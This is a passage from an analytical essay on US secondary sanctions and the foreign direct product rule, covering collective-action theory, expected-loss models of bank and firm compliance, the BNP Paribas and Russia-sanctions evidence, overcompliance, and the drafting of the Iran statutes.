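# Secondary Sanctions and Extraterritorial Export Rules: Making Reluctant States and Firms Enforce

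## Uneven enforcement and the two American remedies

Economic restrictions are limits that one or more governments place on dealings with a target, such as a ban on buying its oil, a freeze on its bank balances, or a refusal to sell it chipmaking machines. They work to the extent that everyone who could deal with the target stops. Many of those who could are third parties, meaning states, banks and firms that belong to neither the imposing country nor the target, and they have usually made no commitment to comply. The United States has two main tools for getting them to do so. Secondary sanctions threaten third parties with penalties for dealing with the target, and Washington has used them most fully against Iran's trading partners. The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extends American export licensing to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, and Washington has used it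 against Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and against Chinese chipmakers. Both tools matter to proposals for limiting the most capable AI systems, for instance by capping the computing power used to train them, because such a cap would not restrain states that ignored it.

### Why enforcement is uneven

If one government asks another to stop its firms selling to a target and the second government agrees, its firms lose sales, it has to pay for customs inspectors, and it ends up in a quarrel with the target. Every state that fears the target benefits from weakening it, whether or not that state helped. Olson (1965) drew the general conclusion in *The Logic of Collective Action* that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act for their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers each of them a separate incentive, even when they all agree on the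 goal and how to reach it.

Another difficulty with trade restrictions is that refusing to join them can be profitable. As suppliers leave, the target will offer more to those who remain, so each new member of the coalition raises the reward for staying outside it. Selling the target what others have stopped selling it is called backfilling. Buyers can gain too, since an oil exporter with few customers left has to give discounts. China buys 90% of Iran's oil, as Fortune (2026) reported in August, and Iranian bank branches in Dubai stayed open through a week in which the US Treasury was threatening Iran's partners. China has strategic as well as commercial reasons for the trade, so the figure does not isolate the profit motive, but it does show how concentrated a target's business can become in one country.

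The sociologist Pamela Oliver put the decision into a formula. In Oliver (1980), in *Rewards and Punishments as Selective Incentives for Collective Action*, G(m) stands for the gain to each member of a group when m of them cooperate, C(m) for the cost of cooperating, R for any reward to those who cooperate and N for any punishment of those who do not. A member who expects k others to cooperate will join them when

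R + N > C(k+1) − [G(k+1) − G(k)]

(Oliver averages the right-hand side over the possible values of k.) The bracket is the change in the common benefit from one more participant. In an invented example, if enforcement would cost a state $5 billion a year in trade and its own participation would give it extra security worth $1 billion, rewards and penalties must together exceed $4 billion. For a small trading state, the bracket is close to zero, while C grows as others join because it includes the profit forgone by not backfilling. A coalition may therefore need the largest rewards or penalties to recruit its last few members.

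### Who punishes those who do not punish?

Coercion solves Olson's free-rider problem but creates a second-order one, because someone has to supply the coercion and bear the burden of doing so, while the benefits again go to everyone. Oliver observes that Olson explained how an incentive affects the person who receives it but neglected why anyone would provide it. Two of Olson's critics, Frohlich and Oppenheimer, had already used this gap to argue that such incentives were unimportant. They reasoned that if acting for the group is always irrational, so is bearing the burden of making others act for it. For example, a state may forbid its own firms to trade with a target but still decline to penalise the foreign bank that finances everyone else's trade.

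Robert Axelrod, a political scientist, simulated the problem on a computer in a 1986 paper, *An Evolutionary Approach to Norms*. His players could cheat to gain 3 points, which took 1 point from every other player. Anyone who saw the cheating could punish it, giving up 2 points to take 9 from the cheat, and the strategies that scored best spread in the next generation. Because punishers lost points, players who left punishment to others did better, and the norm against cheating tended to collapse. Axelrod then added what he called a metanorm, which let players also punish anyone who saw cheating and ignored it. In his runs, the norm now held. He made few runs and chose the payoffs himself, so the model shows that a metanorm can sustain a norm, but not how often one will.

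In *Collective Action and the Second-Order Free-Rider Problem*, Heckathorn (1989) found that cooperation at the second level was surprisingly robust compared with cooperation at the first, and concluded that hypocrisy may help collective action start and continue. A government with a patchy enforcement record may therefore still do some good by pressing others to enforce.

Both American remedies have the structure of a metanorm, a norm of punishing those who fail to punish others. Without waiting for a foreign government to punish a local company that trades with Iran, Washington can threaten to cut off the company's bank from dollars if it serves such customers. The bank then closes the account to protect itself. Oliver calls such arrangements incentive chains, and her example is a charity drive that flatters business leaders so that they will pressure their employees. Under the FDPR, the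 link in the chain is a manufacturer, which must turn away a customer or risk losing its own supply of American tools.

The resemblance to Axelrod's model is limited, because any player in his simulation could punish any other, whereas here one state holds nearly all the power to punish. Axelrod listed dominance, the power of one group over another, as a separate support for norms, and the American practice resembles dominance at least as much. Olson's remarks on small groups help explain why the United States would take on the burden of enforcement. He held that small groups take some voluntary action, though less than would be best for the group, and he saw a tendency towards the "exploitation" of the great by the small, in which the member with the most at stake carries the burden and the others benefit without contributing.

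Oliver's model also explains the appeal of threats over subsidies. Rewards go to everyone who cooperates, so they cost more as cooperation spreads, while a threat that everyone believes costs almost nothing to carry out because there is almost no one to punish. Problems arise when someone important doesn't believe the threat. Oliver warns that punishment is often used unevenly and in cycles, and that it can breed hostility that disrupts the cooperation it was meant to enforce.

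Events in 2026 fit the warning. On 24 August the Treasury launched Operation Economic Outcast, which the law firm Steptoe describes as a broad pressure campaign against Iran and the parties that facilitate its trade, finance, logistics and technology procurement. Axios' *Trump's Iran "D-Day" leaves sanctions hammer hanging* (2026) pointed out that the United States already had powerful secondary sanctions but had enforced them only selectively. Any effective campaign would have to hit China, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted, and that carries risks for Washington too. In Oliver's terms, the cost of using the punishment is high in the case that matters most. No higher authority can penalise the United States for holding back, so enforcement ultimately depends on Washington's own willingness to act.

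### Primary and secondary sanctions

Primary sanctions apply to the imposing country's own people and firms and to any dealing that touches its territory or financial system. According to the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, American primary sanctions generally cover entities organised in the United States, American citizens and permanent residents wherever they are, and anyone physically in the country. The programmes on Cuba, Iran and North Korea also cover certain foreign entities that Americans own or control, according to *Introduction to the Office of Foreign Assets Control* (2026), a guide by OFAC, the Treasury office that administers sanctions. A foreigner outside these groups can still break the rules by causing an American person or firm to break them.

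A secondary sanction penalizes a third party for dealing with the target, even where the dealing has no link to the imposing country. American law does not prohibit the foreign bank from doing the business, but the bank can be penalized for it, commonly by losing its correspondent accounts. These are accounts held at other banks, and foreign banks need them to make dollar payments. When a company in Istanbul pays a supplier in Seoul in dollars, their banks normally settle through balances at banks in the United States. A bank that loses those accounts can still serve local customers, but it has little to offer an exporter.

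The BNP Paribas case tests the line between the two. In 2014 the French bank agreed to plead guilty to conspiring to violate two American sanctions statutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's *BNP Paribas Agrees to Plead Guilty and to Pay $8.9 Billion* describes the conduct. From 2004 to 2012 the bank moved more than $8.8 billion through the US financial system for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban entities under sanctions. About $6.4 billion was Sudanese, $1.7 billion was Cuban and at least $650 million was linked to Iran. Staff removed customers' names from payment messages. For Sudan, the bank also used "satellite banks", Arab banks whose accounts disguised where the money came from. A compliance officer warned colleagues in 2005 that this practice amounted to circumventing the American embargo.

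The penalties totaled $8.97 billion, nearly all of it forfeiture. OFAC's $963 million fine counted towards that total. New York's financial regulator required the bank to part with 13 employees, including its group chief operating officer, and suspended dollar clearing through New York for one year for the business lines at fault.

The BNP Paribas case was an enforcement of primary sanctions, though it resembled a secondary sanction because it involved a foreign bank, foreign customers, and a partial loss of access to dollars. iNFOnews' *French bank BNP Paribas pleads guilty, will pay nearly $9 billion* reported that the payments ran through the bank's New York office. The offence was using the American financial system for customers whom American law shut out of it. If the bank had paid the same Sudanese customers in euros, through European banks alone, prosecutors would have lacked that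 basis for charges, and Washington would probably have needed a secondary sanction to reach the business.

By contrast, OFAC designated Golden Global Bank, in Türkiye, during Operation Economic Outcast. According to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Severs Iranian Regime's Financial Lifelines in Türkiye*, OFAC acted because the bank had handled tens of millions of dollars' worth of transactions for the Qods Force, the external arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and had given Iran correspondent access abroad. Those grounds concern whom the bank served and do not depend on a payment having passed through New York. Designation is also an administrative act that requires no guilty plea.

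The line is less clear in practice than in the definitions. OFAC acknowledges that most of its programmes, including those that never mention secondary sanctions, have always let it sanction foreigners for giving "material support" to someone already under sanctions. A listing under these programmes therefore exposes the listed party's foreign partners to the risk of sanctions too. A cautious bank that cannot tell how far this risk extends may refuse business that the rules allow, which is known as overcompliance.

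### Jurisdiction that follows technology

The FDPR applies to goods instead of payments. A chip that a Taiwanese company makes in Taiwan for a Chinese buyer can need a licence from Washington if engineers designed it with American software or the factory used American machines, even if no dollars change hands. Jurisdiction depends on the technology, whereas for a primary sanction it depends on persons and territory. Unlike a secondary sanction, the FDPR is a direct command, so a foreign firm that ships without the licence breaks American law. The command has force abroad because of a choke point, which is a product or service that many need, few supply and one government can cut off. American chip-design software and chipmaking equipment are choke points for chipmakers, as dollar accounts are for banks.

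| Tool | What brings a foreign firm within reach | What the firm risks | Who runs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary sanction | An American person, American soil or the US financial system in the deal | Fines, forfeiture, prosecution | OFAC, with the Justice Department for crimes |
| Secondary sanction | Business with the target; no American link needed | A place on a sanctions list, or loss of US correspondent accounts | OFAC, with the State Department |
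| FDPR | American technology, software or equipment behind the product | Penalties for unlicensed export, loss of American supplies | BIS |

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN list), which has thousands of names. Americans must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed person and may not deal with that person. The same rules apply to any entity that is at least half owned by listed persons, even if the entity itself is not listed. OFAC also has milder lists, including a kind that bars American banks from opening or keeping correspondent accounts for a named foreign bank but does not freeze that bank's assets. A drafter who wants to scare a large bank without ruining it will consider this kind first.

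The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a separate part of the Treasury, collects and analyses reports of suspicious payments. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handles export controls. It issues licences and keeps the Entity List, which names foreign parties to whom exports need a licence. Listing does not freeze a party's assets. A footnote to an entry can attach an FDPR, which extends the licence requirement to foreign-made goods.

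### Three questions for judging a measure

Third-party compliance can be judged by what banks, shippers and manufacturers stopped doing. Cyrus Vance Jr., then Manhattan's district attorney, said that the BNP Paribas case and six earlier ones had fundamentally changed how all banks conduct their business. He was praising his own office's work, but his claim does address compliance, though not whether Sudan was any poorer. Compliance can also be shallow, since customers refused by well-known banks can move their money through lesser-known ones. *US imposes sanctions on dozens linked to Iran's shadow banking networks* (Shalal, 2026) reports that FinCEN identified nearly $15 billion of activity between January 2025 and August 2026 that it thought potentially linked to Iranian shadow banking.

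Widespread compliance may do little to reduce the target's capability or income if one large backfiller continues to replace the lost trade, while partial compliance may reduce them a lot if the few firms that comply are the only ones able to make the product. Measuring the effect also requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway, because oil revenue falls when the price falls, and a chipmaker may miss its targets for engineering reasons.

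The official test of sanctions is whether the target changed its policy, since OFAC describes them as a means of changing the target's behaviour. This is the hardest test to pass, because a government can lose a great deal of income and carry on. Alex Zerden, a former Treasury official, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the 2026 campaign against Iran offered no clearer "theory of economic or military victory" than the 47 years of measures before it. His complaint is about the missing link between hurting a target and changing its behaviour. Some measures can work without that link. An export rule meant to keep advanced chips from a military succeeds if the chips do not arrive, whatever the target government thinks, and a limit on AI training that works by withholding hardware would be judged the same way.

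## Estimating whether a threat will change a third party's behaviour

Someone designing a secondary sanction can start with a calculation for each bank, shipper or manufacturer whose behaviour has to change. Let G be what the third party gains from the forbidden dealing, L what it would lose if Washington cut it off, and p the probability it puts on that happening. If it carries on, it can expect G − p×L. If it stops, it gives up the gain, and its own government may penalise it for obeying a foreign power. Call that penalty B and its probability q, so that stopping is worth −q×B. The third party does better by stopping when

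p×L > G + q×B

The money terms have to cover the same period. A bank that expects to lose its dollar accounts for five years should compare five years of lost business with five years of profit from the target. The probability p is the third party's own estimate of the risk of punishment, which may be well above or below the real rate. It includes only the extra risk that comes from carrying on, so a bank that thinks Washington may list it whatever it does has less reason to stop.

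### Three worked cases

The figures in the table are invented illustrations. The last column gives the probability of punishment above which each third party would stop.

| Illustration | G | L | q×B | p | p×L | Result | Stops if p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Refinery with no dollar business | $50m | $5m | 0 | Any | $5m at most | Carries on | Never stops |
| Mid-sized bank | $20m | $2bn | 0 | 5% | $100m | Stops | 1% |
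| The same bank under a blocking law | $20m | $2bn | $100m | 5% | $100m | Carries on | 6% |
| Giant bank | $100m | $50bn | 0 | 0.1% | $50m | Carries on | 0.2% |

The refinery buys cheap crude and sells fuel at home, both without using dollars. Even certain punishment would cost it only $5 million against a gain of $50 million, so making the threat more credible would not change its behaviour. Washington would have to threaten a business the refinery depends on, such as a tanker owner, an insurer or a bank with its own dollar accounts.

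The mid-sized bank's forbidden business is small compared with everything else it does in dollars, so a 5% risk of sanctions is more than enough to make it stop. A blocking law, which forbids persons under a state's jurisdiction to obey another state's extraterritorial measures, can reverse this result. China has such a law, and a 10% chance of a $1 billion penalty would add the $100 million shown in the table to the bank's expected cost of complying with the sanctions. The bank would then have a slight incentive to continue the forbidden business, but Washington could make it comply again by raising p from 5% to a little over 6%.

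Blocking laws matter less if governments rarely apply them. The European Union has one to protect its firms from American secondary sanctions, but according to KSE (2025), a study from the Kyiv School of Economics, the EU has probably at times quietly welcomed such sanctions, for instance against Russia. A European bank that shares this view would set q close to zero in a Russian case. Cuba is different. *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that euro-area suppliers sold Cuba an average of $463 million in sensitive goods a year from 2021 to 2025, more than China's $290 million. Those suppliers fall under the EU's blocking law and could trade in a currency that Washington does not control, which would also reduce L.

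### Why p falls as the third party grows

Between the mid-sized bank and the giant, L rises 25-fold while p falls 50-fold, so the expected loss halves. The fall in p reflects what the sender itself stands to lose. Cutting off a small bank barely harms the United States. A giant bank owes money to American banks, lends dollars to companies around the world and finances imports that American consumers buy, so suddenly cutting it off could set off a wider panic. Its government may also retaliate. Everyone involved, including the giant bank, can see this. Washington cut off Bank of Kunlun, a smaller Chinese lender, over Iran in 2012 and has spared China's largest banks.

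A smaller penalty may therefore deter a very large bank more than the threat of total exclusion. If Washington threatened a $3 billion penalty and the bank saw a 5% chance of it being imposed, the expected loss would be $150 million and the bank would stop. The expected loss from total exclusion in the table is a third of that.

The giant-bank case assumes that a board treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $50 billion as equivalent to a certain loss of $50 million. Most boards would pay much more than that to avoid a loss that could destroy the bank. A giant bank may also earn far less than $100 million from the target. Either factor could change the result, and the Chinese evidence from 2024 suggests that they sometimes do.

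### Choke points and joint threats

The size of L depends on how hard it is to do without the United States. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) argue that global networks tend to grow unevenly, leaving a few hubs with most of the connections. A state can turn a hub into a weapon if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions able to use it. It can then shut others out (the "chokepoint effect") or watch the traffic passing through (the "panopticon effect"). In the compliance inequality, the power to exclude raises L, and the power to watch raises p by making secret dealings easier to find.

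Dollar banking fits their description closely. *Financial Sanctions and the Global Payments Network* (Matvos and Neiman, 2026) uses licensed data on which banks hold correspondent accounts with which others. Among banks in emerging and developing economies that list any correspondents, 90% have one for dollars and 34% have one for yuan, according to a research brief from the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Ten banks account for 77% of the dollar network's centrality, a measure of how likely someone following links between banks at random is to land on a given bank. The figure is 51% for the euro and 52% for the yuan.

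*Putting Economics Back Into Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2025) brings such threats into standard economic models. It treats a hegemon as a country that can coordinate many threats at once, through its own firms and their business partners abroad. A foreign firm that defies the hegemon on one matter loses all of those relationships together. A Turkish machine-tool maker might accept losing one American customer, but would be more hesitant if it would also lose its bank and its software supplier. L is then the combined value of all the relationships the firm would lose.

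Their theory also limits what a hegemon can demand. Foreign firms and governments comply voluntarily, and only while the bundle is worth more to them than the concession. The inequality differs from this theory in how it treats p, the probability of punishment. In the theory, punishment under a joint threat follows automatically from defiance, whereas a giant bank carries on mainly because it doubts that Washington would punish it.

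### Coalitions and sanctions busters

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, warned in a 2003 article, *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, against judging sanctions only by the ones that governments impose. A target that expects to give in will usually do so when threatened, to avoid the sanctions, so those that are imposed are disproportionately the ones that were unlikely to work. The same bias affects judgments about third parties. A bank that drops its Russian clients after a warning never appears on a sanctions list, so a sanctions designer who counts only listings will miss the threat's main effect.

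Drezner's earlier book, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (2000), attributes the collapse of sanctioning coalitions more to enforcement than to bargaining. Governments agree to sanctions, then give in to domestic firms that want to resume trade. The backing of an international organisation helps them resist this pressure. A government that is committed to a coalition will punish its firms for continuing to trade, so B changes sign and works in Washington's favour. Governments outside the coalition rarely do this unprompted. *A game of cat and mouse*, from the Centre for Eastern Studies (OSW) in Warsaw, found that they typically did not act against evasion of the Russia sanctions until the sanctioning states pressed them.

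*Busted Sanctions* (2015), by the political scientist Bryan Early, distinguishes sanctions busting through trade, which firms do for profit, from busting through aid, which governments provide for political reasons and at their own expense. Allies of the sender are often among those who do it for profit. The distinction limits what a designer can do with the inequality. A trader's G is a sum of money that a large enough p×L can exceed, but a patron government that wants the target to survive may value the dealing more than any bank penalty could match.

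G includes the premium a target pays for backfilling. The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* reported a study by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, which found that the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by an average of 87% for buyers in Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere. Russia therefore got less for its money, which is a partial success for the controls.

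Large states can bargain over this premium directly. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) extends a model of sanctions on Russian crude to include a large third country that sets trade policy in its own interest. Russia and India reached an arrangement that raised their oil trade well above its pre-sanctions level and gave India a discount. The paper also shows that world trade has spread across more countries over the long run, so a sender today probably faces more third countries with something to offer the target.

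### Tests on firms, 2021 to 2023

The best firm-level test of L comes from Türkiye, which did not impose sanctions on Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. *Trading around Geopolitics* (Corsetti, Demir and Javorcik, 2026) uses monthly Turkish customs records from January 2021 to December 2023, broken down by firm, product, destination, currency and method of payment. It compares exports to Russia with exports to the rest of the world, excluding re-exports, and counts a firm as Western if a European or American company owned at least 10% of it.

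Turkish exports to Russia rose by about 33% relative to Turkish exports elsewhere. More than 8,000 firms without Western owners began selling there, and together with existing exporters they added a net $3.3 billion a year. Western-owned affiliates cut their sales to Russia by $0.4 billion. The economists estimate that holding back cost these affiliates about $230 million a year in revenue, equivalent to facing a tariff of up to 42%. Affiliates of non-Western multinationals behaved much like Turkish firms.

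This is what the inequality predicts, since a firm with Western owners and customers has more to lose (a higher L). But Western companies were also under pressure from shareholders and the press to leave Russia, and the study cannot fully separate the effect of that pressure from fear of secondary sanctions. Concern for appearances may have played a part, since Western affiliates held back from direct trade with Russia but showed no similar restraint in exports to Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan or Armenia, which are common transshipment routes.

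*To Comply or Not to Comply*, a study of supply chains in neutral countries, found similar results. Firms that exported more to sanctioning countries complied more, while domestic firms in neutral countries increased their sales of sanctioned goods to Russia. Firms that bought more of their inputs from sanctioning countries tended to reroute sanctioned products to Russia, even though they had supplies to lose. Dependence on Western goods evidently does little by itself if no one expects the supplier to check where the goods end up.

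Banks may be better targets for pressure than exporters. Jiao and Wei's *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* uses records of individual Russian trade transactions to compare trade sanctions with financial ones (the removal of Russian banks from the SWIFT payment-messaging system and the departure of Western banks from Russia). Trade sanctions cut Russia's trade with the West and diverted some of it to countries such as China and India. Financial sanctions also reduced trade with non-Western countries, though by less than trade with the West. After the first round of SWIFT removals, exports to Russia fell by 24.0% from the EU and by about 4.6% from China. Increased use of the yuan weakened the effect. None of these measures was a secondary sanction on a third-country bank, so the study supports targeting banks but doesn't test whether threatening them would work.

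### The December 2023 order

On 22 December 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14114, which threatened foreign banks with secondary sanctions. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024), a law firm's summary, explains that OFAC could now sanction a foreign bank for a significant transaction connected with Russia's military-industrial base, whether the bank acted "knowingly or unknowingly". Tandon's *U.S. Starts Targeting Banks That Help Russian War in Ukraine* (2023), an AFP report, says that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, warned that anyone supporting the war effort risked losing access to the American financial system.

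There was plenty of trade to stop. Russia imported $12.5 billion of high-priority items such as microelectronics and navigation gear in 2023, only 2% less than before the war, according to FREE Policy Briefs. Mainland China accounted for 56.3% of these imports, Hong Kong for 19.3%, Türkiye for 5.7% and the United Arab Emirates for 4.2%.

Turkish banks reacted within weeks. The finance blog Moneyness (2024) reported that they halted all Russian transactions for a month and stopped opening accounts for Russian customers. It also cited a Reuters figure showing that Turkish exports to Russia fell 39% in January from a year earlier. Mind.ua's *Threat of secondary US sanctions cuts off Russia's foreign trade*, citing the Financial Times, reported that exports fell by a third to $2.1 billion over the first quarter. Exports of dual-use goods, which have civilian and military uses, to Russia and its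 neighbours fell by 40% to $93 million. Because that total includes the neighbours, simple rerouting through Kazakhstan, Azerbaijan or Georgia does not explain the drop.

These dual-use figures also show why banks are easier to influence than exporters. A 40% fall to $93 million means that trade fell by about $62 million in the quarter, from about $155 million. If we assume banks earned 1% on the payments, the whole Turkish banking sector gave up about $620,000, while the exporters lost their full profit on the goods. A bank with billions of dollars at stake would give up its share of that income even if p were tiny.

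Part of the Turkish fall may be a return to normal after the exceptional trade of 2023, and a comparison with the previous year cannot separate this from the order's effect. Still, the timing and the banks' conduct make it hard to believe that the order had no effect. The firm-level data that Corsetti and colleagues used end in the month Biden signed it. None of the published studies described here separates the order's effect from that of other pressures. These included warnings from officials who toured Türkiye, the UAE and other countries, telling companies they could lose access to G7 markets, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

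China's largest banks were among those that pulled back, although the logic of the giant-bank case implies they should have carried on. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 20/2024* (2024) relayed press reports that Bank of China, China Construction Bank and ICBC were refusing payments from sanctioned Russian firms and demanding extensive paperwork for others. These banks had worldwide business to protect, and OSW contrasted the position of China's most globalised banks with Beijing's wish to keep its influence in Russia. G was probably small too, since payments for Russian arms suppliers are a minor line of business for any of them.

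Smaller banks took over some of the work after Bank of China stopped dealing with sanctioned Russian lenders. The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024) described a new payment channel through regional banks near the Russian border, which could escape American notice for a time. Like the refinery in the worked cases, these banks earn a large share of their income from Russian trade and have little need for dollars. The designer therefore has to consider how a threat would affect both the most exposed bank and the least exposed one that can handle the payments.

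Trade figures for 2024 rule out a lasting break in trade with Russia, although trade in military goods could have fallen more sharply than the totals. Russia's trade with China grew by 1.6% to $137 billion in the first half of the year, while its imports from China fell by just over 1% to $62 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2024). Payments in priority areas still ran smoothly, and smaller businesses had most of the trouble. Russia's imports from all countries fell by about 8% over the first eight months, according to central bank figures in bne IntelliNews' *US financial sanctions on Russia are working*, with disruptions lasting a few months at a time until traders found new ways to pay. By October, Chinese exports to Russia were 26.7% higher than a year before (Nurmamat, South China Morning Post).

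The evidence for the Gulf is little more than official claims. bne IntelliNews' *US claims sanctions success* reports an interview in which Wally Adeyemo, then deputy Treasury secretary, said that financial flows between Russia and the UAE, Türkiye and Kazakhstan had been disrupted. Adeyemo had an interest in saying so. But the Bank of Russia, which had reason to play down the damage, also acknowledged that wider sanctions and pressure on friendly countries were hurting export revenue and complicating oil payments, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia*.

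Matvos and Neiman followed banks from 2021 to 2025 in Russia, Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Myanmar, the four countries where sanctions expanded most. The share of banks sanctioned by the United States that had a dollar correspondent fell from 87% to 28%. These banks also lost yuan correspondents, which suggests that some Chinese banks were unwilling to serve them even in China's own currency. Unsanctioned banks in those countries also lost connections in dollars, euros and pounds, and they turned to the yuan. Kyrgyz trade became harder in other ways too. *The Slow Strangulation of Russia*, from the Center for European Policy Analysis, reported that Chinese suppliers had begun to demand export declarations for goods paid for from Kyrgyzstan.

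The study covers the whole wave of sanctions and does not single out the December order. Some of the retreat is also older. Thompson's *The new iron curtain* found that correspondent banks had been leaving Kyrgyzstan and its neighbours over the previous decade because of compliance costs. The move to the yuan was largely confined to the heavily sanctioned countries. Elsewhere, the share of cross-border connections for which the yuan offered the shortest route rose by only about one percentage point.

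A threat also weakens if banks see few punishments. According to CSIS, 17% of American designations under the Russia programme hit people or firms outside Russia, mostly in China, the UAE and Türkiye. CEPA has since described new American designations as "an inconsistent trickle". The EU has meanwhile begun to threaten whole countries. In its 2026 sanctions, it used its anti-circumvention tool for the first time, against Kyrgyzstan, according to KSE's *2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026).

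### Overcompliance

Overcompliance can be rational when L is very large. Suppose a lawful customer brings in $500,000 and costs $100,000 to screen. If a mistake could cost the bank $2 billion, the customer is worth keeping only when the chance of a punishable mistake is below one in 5,000. An order that covers unknowing transactions makes that standard harder to meet, because good faith is no longer a full defence. Dropping every customer from the country is cheaper than examining each one.

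The Turkish response to the December order went well beyond arms. The order did not explicitly target energy, yet seven sources told Reuters that it had complicated some Turkish payments for Russian crude (*Turkish-Russian trade cools amid fresh US sanctions threat*, Daily Sabah, 2024). Western affiliates in Türkiye had also cut their exports of unsanctioned goods. Similarly, the American and European sanctions of 2014 on parts of the Russian economy did not restrict any particular currency, but Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry (2025), in *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit*, found that the dollar's share of international bank claims on Russia fell from 65% in 2014 to 25% in 2021. The euro's share rose from 20% to 45%, so part of the caution about dollars shifted lending into euros.

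American officials do not necessarily regard this as a defect. Adeyemo said that banks were growing more cautious about any business with Russia, "which is exactly what we wanted". He was right from an enforcer's point of view, since a vague threat can stop dealings that no inspector would have found, although its designers cannot control which dealings it stops.

American law exempts humanitarian trade with Iran, but in 2019 Human Rights Watch found that fear of secondary sanctions had largely deterred international banks and firms from Iranian business, including exempt transactions. It concluded that the sanctions had almost certainly contributed to documented shortages in Iran, from epilepsy drugs to chemotherapy medicines. It also reported that a European company had refused to sell special bandages for patients with epidermolysis bullosa, a disease that makes the skin blister and tear,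 even though the bandages were exempt.

How widespread the shortages were is disputed. An article in Just Security argues that Iran has not suffered systemic shortages of food and medicine under sanctions, and that inflation does more harm by making them unaffordable for ordinary people. The two accounts are compatible, because a country can have enough medicine overall while patients with rare diseases go without. But they call for different remedies. SIPRI (2021), the Stockholm peace research institute, reviews exemptions and special payment channels for humanitarian trade. These can help when a bank is afraid to process an order for bandages, but a payment channel doesn't help a family that can no longer afford them.

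## Drafting secondary sanctions: the Iran programme

The wording of a secondary sanction partly determines how much lawful trade it stops. A drafter has to decide what conduct to punish, how much of it to tolerate, what a third party must have known, how heavy the penalty should be, how the third party can escape it, and who may waive it. The United States has made these choices differently in each of its main Iran measures.

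The Comprehensive Iran Sanctions, Accountability, and Divestment Act of 2010 (CISADA) threatened foreign banks with the loss of their American correspondent accounts. Section 1245 of the annual defence act for 2012 extended the threat to banks that dealt with Iran's central bank, which collected the country's oil money. The Iran Freedom and Counter-Proliferation Act of 2012 (IFCA) extended secondary sanctions beyond banks to whole industries. Executive Order 13902, which President Trump signed in January 2020, lets the Treasury add industries. The order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the law behind most American sanctions.

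| Measure | Conduct | Threshold and knowledge | Penalty | Way out | Who may waive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CISADA | Banking for the Revolutionary Guards or for blacklisted Iranian banks | Significant, and the bank knew or should have known | Loss of US correspondent accounts, or strict conditions on them | End the business and satisfy the Treasury | Treasury secretary, in the national interest |
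| Section 1245 | Banking for Iran's central bank or other designated Iranian banks | As above | As above | Home country significantly cuts its purchases of Iranian oil | President, for 120 days at a time |
| IFCA | Belonging to Iran's energy, shipping or shipbuilding sectors, or supplying them | None for belonging; significant and knowing for supplying | Asset freeze, a menu of lesser penalties, or loss of accounts | Oil exception as above; due diligence for insurers | President, for 180 days at a time |
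| Executive Order 13902 | Operating in a listed sector, or trading in goods and services for it | None for operating; significant and knowing for trading | Asset freeze, or loss of accounts for banks | Stop and ask for removal from the list | Treasury, by issuing licences |

### Conduct, threshold and knowledge

CISADA mainly punishes banks for whom they serve, so a compliance officer in Seoul can check a customer against a published list of Iranian banks and Revolutionary Guard companies. Under Executive Order 13902, people can be sanctioned for working in certain industries, and no list of names can identify everyone who does. The order first covered construction, mining, manufacturing and textiles, and the Treasury later added finance, petroleum and petrochemicals. With sector rules, the government doesn't have to identify every new front company, but honest traders can't be sure which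 activities a sector includes.

Some sanctions thresholds are dollar amounts. The Iran Sanctions Act of 1996 penalises investing $20 million or more in Iran's oil industry within a year. Since 2010 it has also penalised selling Iran refined fuel worth $1 million in one deal or $5 million over 12 months. Firms can know exactly where such a limit lies, but they can also invest $19 million without crossing it.

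CISADA and its successors use the word "significant" instead, and the Treasury's regulations attach no amount to it. They direct officials to consider the size, number and frequency of the transactions, their type and purpose, whether managers knew about them, whether they formed a pattern, how close the bank was to the sanctioned party, how far the business undermined the law's aims, and whether anyone tried to hide it. The Treasury can also consider anything else it thinks relevant. If two banks handled identical $5 million payments and one deleted the customer's name, that bank would face a much greater risk of sanctions. A drafter who wants less overcompliance could combine the two methods by setting a dollar floor below which nothing counts as significant and applying the list of factors above it.

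Some measures have no threshold. In 2026 Iran began demanding tolls and other undertakings from ships in the Strait of Hormuz. A law-firm briefing, Debevoise's *Operation Economic Outcast* (2026), explains that foreign shipowners now risk secondary sanctions for accepting insurance from certain Iranian bodies or answering their requests for information in return for safe passage, even if no money changes hands.

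In the Iran statutes, "knowingly" covers someone who should have known as well as someone who did, so a bank can't protect itself by not asking. The December 2023 order on Russia went further and covered banks that acted unknowingly. Executive Order 13902, as Steptoe sets out, exposes anyone who operates in a listed sector, but someone who only trades with the sector must have knowingly engaged in a significant transaction for significant goods or services. A Malaysian firm that repairs airliners in Tehran is therefore exposed whatever the size of its workshop, while a Malaysian wholesaler whose parts end up there can still argue about how much it sold and what it knew.

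IFCA gave insurers a further defence if they had set up and enforced proper controls against covering forbidden voyages. This defence is worth copying because it rewards firms for screening their customers instead of dropping them.

### How an exception turned a ban into a ratchet

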